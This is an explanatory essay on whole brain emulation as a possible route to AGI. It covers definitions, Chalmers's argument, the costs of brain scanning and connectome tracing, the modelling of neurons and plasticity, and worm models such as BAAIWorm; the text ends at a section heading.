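# Whole brain emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence, and why an emulated mind would be hard to interpret or improve

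## What a whole brain emulation is and why it would count as general intelligence

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. A model of a person's brain should be able to reason, talk, plan and work as that person did. Emulation would therefore be one route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and found meaningful progress only in small animals such as worms, fish larvae and flies.

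*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the basic plan, which is to scan the structure of one brain in detail and build software from the scan that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. People often call this "uploading", though that word also covers gradually replacing the parts of a living brain, which *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) mentions alongside scanning.

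### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron collects signals from other cells, and when the combined input is strong enough, it fires, sending a short electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre to other cells. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire, and some synapses have a much stronger effect than others.

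A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others, down to single synapses. It leaves out much of what determines how strongly each connection acts. A brain learns and remembers through plasticity, which means changes in its synapses and neurons. Over a lifetime, connections strengthen or weaken, new ones grow, and old ones disappear. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how large groups of neurons respond.

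### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing that other machine's low-level functions. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics their internal causes, at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction, writing that an emulation behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

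Emulation also has a strict mathematical definition. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t and receives an input I. A rule f gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a set tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model that works quite differently inside and produces the right outputs only because of a well-chosen G.

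Taken literally, this definition would probably rule out emulating a brain. As few as three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation of a person would then have to act in ways the person might well have acted, even if it did not always make the same choices.

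The phrase "suitable level of description" leaves a lot open. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the bits in memory and the operations on them, and ignores the voltages in the chips. Neuroscientists do not yet know which features of a brain correspond to the bits. For practical purposes Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the survey, define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have before they will call it an emulation at all. Such a model must:

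- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- model each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a simplified unit without any spatial shape that adds up its inputs and fires;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spikes, which is a matter of milliseconds.

A model counts as "whole brain" in the full survey if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The website's threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

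A model could pass this test and still reproduce the brain poorly, because the criteria cover what goes into the model, and its accuracy is measured separately. The criteria also don't require plasticity, so a frozen emulation, which passes signals between neurons but cannot form lasting memories, could qualify. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, prefers a higher standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells, neurons modelled in several compartments, and a virtual body.

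The missing plasticity matters a good deal for general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable tasks, in many different fields. A worker who could learn nothing new would do poorly in most of those fields. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success are therefore more useful here than the minimal criteria. The fourth level, "species generic" emulation, requires the full range of human behaviour and learning. The fifth requires the memories and skills of a particular person, and a later one requires the ability to fill a normal human job. An emulation at the fourth level or above is a plausible AGI. An emulated accountant could not perform surgery, but could study medicine, and the makers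 could also scan a surgeon.

### Three sources for a copy

The structure of a person's brain, its activity while they are alive, and their outward behaviour all carry information about their mind, and an attempt to copy that mind could start from any of the three.

Mapping a brain's structure down to its synapses requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Recording activity requires a living brain and uses electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up as neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary, because the wiring shows which neurons can influence which, while the recordings add information missing from the wiring, such as firing rates and timing. Researchers can then check the finished model against further recordings.

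Some projects aim to build a digital twin, a model trained on recordings of one brain or brain region to predict its activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on an effort to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and noted that its usefulness and feasibility are in question. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) described a twin more ambitiously, as a recreation of a single brain that would keep the original's ability to learn, adapt and respond. But a model can predict a brain's activity well without producing it by the same internal steps. A digital twin is therefore a simulation, though perhaps a very detailed one, until someone shows that the steps match too.

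Behaviour is by far the easiest of these traces to collect. A large language model trained on enough of a person's writing and speech will reproduce that person's word choices, preferences and opinions. Schons classes this as simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the same of a model trained on someone's diary. Many different inner states could have produced the same text, so a serious attempt at emulation starts from structure and uses recorded activity to calibrate and test the model.

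### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the case for emulation as a route to human-level AI its clearest form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. In outline the argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
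3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A defeater is anything that keeps people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument is about what people will be able to do, and they may choose not to do it.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He takes most seriously the objection from a strong form of dualism, which holds that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that no artificial system could reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this version. He argues that even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, there is not much reason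 to think its role is beyond emulation, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that physical processes can in principle be simulated as closely as one likes, so a good enough simulation of the brain's smallest parts would emulate the whole. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought, and J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Chalmers answers all three by pointing out that an AI need not be a computer in the classical sense. Penrose, for example, holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that these processes are mechanical, so engineers might build devices that use them too.

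That answer works better for Chalmers's conclusion than for emulation in software. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an ordinary computer could in principle compute everything about brain activity that affects behaviour. If Penrose is right, that assumption is false, and a copy would need exotic hardware.

They also need what they call scale separation, which an argument from physics does not supply. Simulating every particle in a brain may be beyond any computer, so there has to be a level between the atom and the whole brain below which finer detail stops making a difference. They accept that emulation would be infeasible without it. When Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, pointed to his long timescale. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate cells, their connections and their plasticity very well, a second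 century for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The second premise is the one that laboratory evidence could most easily undermine, and three centuries is a generous allowance.

John Searle and Ned Block attacked the third premise, arguing that a system might behave exactly as a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks a system that copies our internal computational structure would also copy the important inner aspects of mind. But his argument does not depend on this, since he stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or would produce. An emulated physicist who does good physics therefore counts as intelligent whether or not the emulation feels anything, and would change the world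 just as much.

Other critics doubted that a model of the brain alone would be enough, since human intelligence also depends on a body and a culture. Chalmers replies that these could be emulated too, though this would take more computing power.

Given the stipulation, the third premise is close to true by definition, because a successful emulation is one that reproduces human patterns of behaviour. But "dispositions" include what the system would do in circumstances nobody has tested, and a match with recorded behaviour is only partial evidence of that.

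### Why copying looked attractive

The argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence, which was much of its appeal. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds from knowing why it is organised that way. They proposed that an emulator needs a database of the first kind of knowledge and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge whether or not the experimenters understood it. Chalmers likewise thought that brute-force emulation could come first and theory later, once people had an emulation to experiment on. How far anyone can copy a brain without understanding it is disputed, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves conceded that some functional understanding is necessary.

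The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that emulation is attractive because it needs a working substitute only for what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for everything useful that a whole brain does. The simpler cells are, the coarser the scans and the smaller the computers that emulation would need. Hanson bet that cells are easier to model than brains, because the cells that researchers have emulated in the early stages of sight and hearing do fairly simple jobs.

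In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. That comparison is now dated, since by 2025 Schons was writing that large language models had surpassed people in many cognitive tasks. These models are trained on huge amounts of text, which requires no brain scan and, like emulation, no theory of intelligence. *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper on routes to general AI, had already argued that faithfully copying brains was unlikely to be the fastest route, because it forgoes the efficiency of abstracting general principles and building only those.

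### What a human-level copy might lack

If people can build an emulation without understanding intelligence, they can also finish one without understanding it. The system might do everything its original could do and still fall short in four ways:

- Interpretability is how far people can explain what a system is computing and why, in terms that let them predict it.
- Compactness is how short a complete description of the system is, compared with what the system can do.
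- A guarantee in new situations is a well-founded assurance about how the system will behave outside its observed contexts, the situations in which someone has recorded or tested the brain or its model.
- Ease of improvement is what Chalmers has in mind when he speaks of an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more of it, and he doubts that emulation is one.

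## Scanning a brain and modelling how it works

To emulate a brain, researchers have to scan it finely enough to recover its wiring and some of its chemistry, and model how each neuron and synapse in the scan behaves over time. Scanning is very expensive, but people know roughly what it involves. The cost of modelling is harder to estimate because nobody yet knows the rules for the brain's slower processes.

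The human brain has 86 billion neurons, connected by somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues' most precise count, 164 trillion plus or minus 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so the figure of 170 trillion that people sometimes use for the whole brain may be too low. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. To follow those fibres reliably, researchers need images with voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, measuring 10 to 20 nanometres on a side.

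### Fixing, cutting and imaging the tissue

After chemically preserving a dead brain, technicians cut it into pieces small enough to process. Slabs about a millimetre thick have worked well so far, though larger brains are harder to cut smoothly.

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, which bring out the cell membranes. They then either slice it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or image the face of a block, shave off a very thin layer and repeat. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes bring the average down to between 100 and 200 million. In the sharp, grey images, a researcher can see that two neurons meet at a synapse and how large the synapse is, but usually can't tell which receptor proteins sit there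 or which ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through) line the membrane.

Expansion microscopy reveals finer detail by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a thin slice in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly in every direction. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, but after a 24-fold expansion it can pick out features that were originally about 15 nanometres across.

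A 2025 method called LICONN showed that light microscopy can be used to map connectomes. Its developers imaged mouse brain tissue at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth, and traced neurons about as accurately as people do with electron microscopy. They also used fluorescent antibodies to mark specific proteins in the same tissue. The markers distinguished synapses that excite the next cell from those that inhibit it, and picked out some gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), which electron microscopes tend to miss.

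LICONN imaged about 17 million voxels a second, roughly a tenth of the speed of a good electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow speed to the fairly cheap microscope its developers used, and think faster optics could close the gap. The chemistry also causes problems. Large pieces of tissue can distort as they swell, and researchers have so far labelled only about 20 proteins in expanded tissue.

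### Tracing the neurons and correcting the errors

Images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, where a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's entire digital storage capacity in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes. Existing methods can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the later steps, which would leave about 20 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte). The largest data centres could store that much.

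Software then has to align the images and work out which voxels belong to which neuron. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, and a single torn or misaligned section can make the software lose track of it. The software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two separate neurons. People then "proofread" the result by checking it against the images and correcting the errors.

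Proofreading has been the main expense. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has far more branches. In 2024 a team published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in which software had identified about 16,000 cells. The original release included only 104 corrected cells. Expert reviewers needed over 3.5 hours per neuron, and at that rate the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

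The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mammals remain much more expensive. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, whereas completing a connectome for a billion dollars would require a total cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

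Two newer approaches might bring the cost down. The first, PATHFINDER, is an AI system from Google Research that proposes many ways of joining neuron fragments and uses a second model to judge which results look like real neurons. On high-quality images, it let a proofreader get through 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that saving applied to the $1,000 cost of proofreading a rodent neuron, the cost would fall to about $12. A mouse connectome would then look affordable, but $12 per neuron would still be over a thousand times too expensive for a human one.

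The other approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit, uses viruses to deliver genes for marker proteins, so each neuron makes a random combination of them, which serves as its barcode. Software could then match two pieces of an axon by their barcodes even if the tissue between them were missing. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are about 33 million barcodes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that in a human brain about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, few enough that their positions could help tell them apart. Getting the genes into the cells is the bigger difficulty. One of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and a person would have to receive it while still alive.

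### What one human scan would take

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

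The researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad") gave his own estimates in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue about his proposal for a crash programme to upload people before 2040. He assumed that technicians would expand the brain 11-fold in each direction, to 1.9 cubic metres, and image it with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane at a time. He also considered imaging the expanded brain with X-rays from synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce very bright beams. This is much faster because X-rays can penetrate thick samples.

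| Method | Instrument-years for one human brain | Instruments needed to finish in ten years | Cost of the instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, at the speed Zanichelli and colleagues assume | 190,000 | 19,000 | $10 billion to $190 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, at LICONN's speed | 900,000 | 90,000 | no estimate |
| Expansion with light-sheet microscopes, from *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* | 6 million | 600,000 | $120 billion |
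| Expansion with synchrotron X-rays, from the same dialogue | 3,000 | 300 beamlines | $3 billion |

These are rough estimates, and most leave out the cost of staff, research and upkeep. The X-ray estimate also assumes that engineers can make the imaging ten times faster. But mass production would probably make the microscopes cheaper. One participant in the dialogue pointed out that if the price fell by 20% with every doubling of output, the last of 600,000 microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first.

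Schons reaches a similar figure by a different method. He expects a first mouse connectome to cost hundreds of millions of dollars once software has taken over the proofreading, and scales this up to about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. Elsewhere in the essay, he guesses that a complete first human emulation would cost tens of billions, which is less than his figure for the connectome alone. The two estimates are consistent only if equipment gets much cheaper in the meantime, and he says the emulation estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

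### Which molecules a copy needs

X-ray imaging is much cheaper and reveals structure well, but it can distinguish very few molecular labels. Whether that rules it out depends on how much of the brain's chemistry an emulation needs, in addition to its shape and wiring.

In the dialogue, Dalrymple set out a standard argument for ignoring most of a neuron's contents. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. The rest of the signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so the processing that underlies thought must happen in membranes and synapses, and a scan can leave out the genes and the rest of the cell's interior.

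Dalrymple accepted the argument but thought people concluded too much from it. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape each spike, and he guessed that at least dozens of these behave differently enough to matter. A scan would have to measure the density of each kind across every neuron. He suggested repeatedly washing one set of fluorescent labels out of the expanded tissue and adding another, or building labels that each combine several colours. He put the chance that membrane proteins would hold up the project at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would do so at about 30%.

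Researchers may be able to infer a neuron's properties from its shape. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, which researchers could recognise by shape. Dalrymple was doubtful, because he thinks much of what people remember lies in the receptor densities at individual synapses, which differ between cells of the same type. But a 2021 study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. If size and shape predicted the other properties too, X-rays might be enough. To test this, researchers would still have to label the proteins in samples from every region of the brain.

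Even a complete map of membrane proteins would leave out neuromodulators and hormones, which are central to Eric Mandelbaum's paper *Everything and More* in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Mandelbaum asks whether a copy of someone's connectome, the wiring diagram of their brain, would have that person's intelligence, personality and experiences. Anyone who answers yes has to accept functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, and believe that the connectome captures everything relevant that the brain does.

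Mandelbaum thinks the second belief is probably false. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse, and can silence a whole circuit or change a neuron from steady firing to bursts. Hormones affect aggression, and drugs can make people calm, sleepy or excited within minutes, probably without changing the connectome. Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation have two options. They can hold that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it, so that a copy needs much more data than people hoped. Or they can accept that some mental states, conscious ones in particular, depend on the biological material itself, so that software could not have them.

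There is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain, but few people planning emulations think it is. Dalrymple wants the receptor densities too, and Schons considers hormones and other modulators necessary. This doesn't mean that a copy would need every molecule. Dopamine acts on large groups of neurons, so a model might need only its concentration in each region. That would add little data, but nobody has shown that it would be accurate enough.

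Mandelbaum also argues that a lack of consciousness could affect an upload's behaviour. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might have no desires and no reason to do any work. This argument depends on the disputed claim that desire requires feeling. Anyone who judges an emulation by its behaviour, as Chalmers does, would also consider an upload that did nothing a failed emulation.

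### Fitting a model to the scan

The scan shows which neurons connect, and the model has to say what each of them does with its input. One of the simplest models that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell as a leaky container for electric charge. Its voltage u changes according to

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t),

where I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, u_rest is the voltage at rest and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley based on experiments with squid axons and published in 1952, adds separate currents for sodium and potassium and reproduces the shape of the spike as well. More detailed versions divide the cell into compartments, so that different branches can process signals separately.

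Modellers have to set the numbers in each of these equations. They used to adjust them by hand until the output looked right, but now they often use automated searches or gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that very different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match to a recording doesn't prove that the settings are correct. Interfering with the brain helps show which settings are correct. In optogenetics, researchers add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons, switch those neurons on or off with light and see how others respond.

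Neither kind of data will be available for a whole human brain soon. Researchers cannot currently use optogenetics to map circuits in living people, and the best probes record from only about 100 human neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and to apply the result to scans of larger brains. Schons calls the idea speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

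*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses two ways to test the pipeline early. Sandberg suggested starting with an artificial network whose computation is known. Researchers would convert it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a fake piece of brain, simulate a scan of it and see whether their methods could recover the original network. Dalrymple suggested using brain organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers could record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether they could predict the recording from the scan alone. However, an organoid has no behaviour, so this test would not show whether a model gets behaviour right.

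### From milliseconds to weeks

Signalling over milliseconds is the best-understood part of the model, because researchers can hold a neuron at a chosen voltage or inject current and measure its response precisely. The main open question is how much detail to keep, which also determines how much computing power an emulation needs.

Over milliseconds to seconds, synapses also change temporarily with use. In a common model of this short-term plasticity, a synapse has a limited stock of resources, of which a fraction x is available. Each spike uses up a share U of what is left, so its effect is proportional to U·x. Between spikes the stock recovers according to

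dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_rec,

where τ_rec is the recovery time. A synapse that fires rapidly therefore weakens, and after a pause it returns to full strength. Simple models of this kind fit laboratory data well.

Long-term plasticity, the kind that matters most for memory, lasts for hours or longer. The best-known rule for it depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires up to some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by roughly A·exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the interval between the spikes and A and τ are constants. If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse weakens. This form of the rule fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, and more complicated versions track groups of spikes or the calcium entering the cell.

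Rewiring is the slowest process. Some changes to synapses take minutes, but remodelling axons and dendrites (the branches that usually receive a neuron's input) can take days or weeks.

Researchers know less about the brain's slower processes, largely because of how they measure the brain. The methods that can image every synapse destroy the tissue, so they yield one snapshot of each brain. To learn the rules of plasticity, researchers would need to track the same synapses, and the chemistry inside the cells, for days in an animal behaving normally. They can do this for small samples at best. Neuromodulators add to the problem because they influence what a brain learns, and scientists have good fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of known neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

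Mistakes in the slow rules are also harder to catch. An error in how a neuron fires shows up as soon as the model is compared with recordings, but if a learning rule strengthens synapses slightly too much, the emulation could behave normally for an hour and go badly wrong after a month.

### What a frozen emulation would lack

One way around the problem is to leave out long-term plasticity. Dalrymple said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The dialogue compared such an upload to the patient known as H.M., who could no longer form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. If anything, the upload would be more impaired, because H.M. could still get better at tasks such as drawing in a mirror, and an emulation without long-term plasticity could not. It might hold a thought while the relevant neurons stayed active, but it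 would not remember the thought afterwards.

People disagree about how useful a frozen copy of a brain would be. One commenter on the dialogue imagined uploading a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and suspected that the frozen copy would do about as well as the student. Another replied that the important learning had happened in the months of practice beforehand. On this view, a frozen copy of a great physicist might know a lot of physics, but could not build one new idea on another for long enough to write an original paper. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows that a copy of the brain's electrical structure alone might be useful and fairly easy to make.

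The second commenter has the better argument about general intelligence, because the olympiad exam tests only skills the student already has. Written notes could make up for some of what a frozen emulation forgot, as they do for people with amnesia, but the emulation would have to reread them every time.

The importance of slow learning also weakens the argument that everything relevant happens in fast-acting membranes, because that argument covers only what a brain does in a second or so. Another commenter gave the example of *C. elegans*, a worm that changes its preferred temperature with experience. The change takes hours and depends on new proteins made inside a neuron, which a map of the worm's membranes might not reveal.

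### Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Sandberg uses the term "nonorganicism" for the assumption that people can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this assumption in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He associates it with Dalrymple and Robin Hanson, but warns that he may be misreading them. The view does fit Hanson's bet that brain cells are simple. It also fits Dalrymple's plan, in which a machine-learning team would turn labelled scans into equations with no separate step for working out what each circuit is for.

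Both sides want a human connectome first. Byrnes would then use it to help reverse engineer the brain, which means working out what its circuits do and writing efficient software that does the same. He thinks the alternative, measuring each type of part and assembling a model from the measurements, is likely to fail, and he cites cases from biology as evidence.

The first concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is simple to describe, the cells are unusually easy to study, and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do, but the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others still took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual neurons. In the model they published in 2008, the neurons release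 oxytocin and a second group of chemicals from their dendrites, and some of the signals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing synapses.

Byrnes's second case is taste aversion. An animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future. According to Byrnes, this doesn't happen if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study found a mechanism that could explain the delay. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex, which begin after 15 to 30 minutes. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would be baffled by results from these cells.

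The third case is the synaptic triad in the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. Three neurons meet there instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite. Byrnes uses it to question the main attraction of copying. Copying looks easier if researchers have to characterise far fewer kinds of low-level part than the number of functional circuits they would otherwise have to understand. Byrnes suspects that the brain has so many odd parts that the two numbers are about equal. He also thinks that the number of circuits is at most in the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these have to specify the rest of the body as well.

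The argument from genes applies to N too, since the same genes have to build the odd parts. A few thousand kinds of part would take a lot of work, but laboratories could divide it up and automate much of it. Working out what a circuit is for is harder to divide up and automate.

Byrnes's stronger argument is that researchers who don't understand what a circuit is for would struggle to know when they had finished emulating it. If an emulation doesn't match the recordings, the cause could be something nobody thought to measure, such as changes in gene activity inside a neuron or in the glia around it. It could also be one of the many receptors that set off chain reactions in a cell and can alter almost anything about it, over almost any length of time. Researchers who know the circuit's purpose can judge whether the mismatch matters and look for the missing piece, but without that knowledge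 they can only adjust the model's parameters. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* had much the same fear, that "endless parameter-fiddling" would produce good fits that hide bad models.

The oxytocin case partly supports the other side, however. The 2008 model worked, and Byrnes himself thinks it succeeded by reproducing the pulses from the bottom up, not by explaining them intuitively. So the researchers did copy a circuit by characterising its parts, but they needed a clear picture of the behaviour they wanted to reproduce. Recordings and experiments that switch neurons on and off provide such targets for fast signalling in a whole brain. There are very few targets for processes that take hours or days, so Byrnes's pessimism looks justified there. Researchers might still learn the slow rules one cell type at a time without any theory of intelligence, but they would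 need to know far more about how the parts work than a scan shows.

A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had been in a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading", proposed skipping the low-level biology. The commenter argued that if the goal is a system that behaves like the original, researchers should train a network directly on behaviour. They would start with a mouse living in an enclosure full of cameras and sensors, and build a virtual copy of the enclosure and the mouse's body. They would then train a neural network to control the virtual body until it moved and reacted as the real mouse did. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans, so that it could later combine scans and behaviour from any animal. The commenter called this distillation, the training of one system to imitate another, and thought neuroscience would help mainly in choosing the network's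 design.

This would avoid having to identify every receptor and chain reaction, and a network trained on months of behaviour might pick up the effects of slow learning even if nobody knew the mechanism. But the result would be a simulation, not an emulation. Another commenter objected that it could miss subtle behaviour that nobody would know to check for. It might also need an enormous amount of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of models trained on recordings of neurons, which carry more information about a brain than behaviour does. It found that even for *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings as existed in 2024.

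## What models built from worm, fly and mouse brains can do

Researchers have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, only for small animals, so the best evidence of what these maps make possible comes from worms and flies. In mammals, the largest detailed maps cover about a cubic millimetre, and modellers have to estimate most of the connections they use.

### A worm with 300 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. Biologists published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. They traced about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions by hand, combining images from several animals. Later maps of individual worms, which Zanichelli and colleagues review, suggest that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

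Mapping the worm's nervous system did not quickly lead to a complete model of it. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Its developers had electrical measurements for only a few of those channels and inferred the rest from other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but its nervous system gets no feedback from its body, and it cannot yet follow a scent or learn.

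BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024, adds feedback between the worm's movement and its senses. As the university's National Biomedical Imaging Center explained in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the virtual worm has 96 muscles and moves through a simulated fluid in which the food concentration varies. The concentration drives its sensory neurons, the network contracts its muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next.

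Each neuron in BAAIWorm consists of many tiny compartments, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted synapse strengths until the network's activity resembled activity recorded in living worms.

The team scored the result by comparing how strongly each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, which means the typical error was about 0.28, fairly large on a scale from −1 to 1. The score also mainly measures fit, since the team had tuned the model to produce this kind of activity. The virtual worm zigzags towards food as real worms do, and removing its synapses or gap junctions disrupts its forward motion, but the model covers no other behaviour.

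The imaging centre describes BAAIWorm as a simulation of all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the full network as future work. If they are right, the model includes less than half of the worm's neurons. The modWorm software, from *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, uses the complete connectome. Its simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards when the right neurons are stimulated, and a well-timed stimulus can make it turn.

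### Signals that the worm's wiring failed to predict

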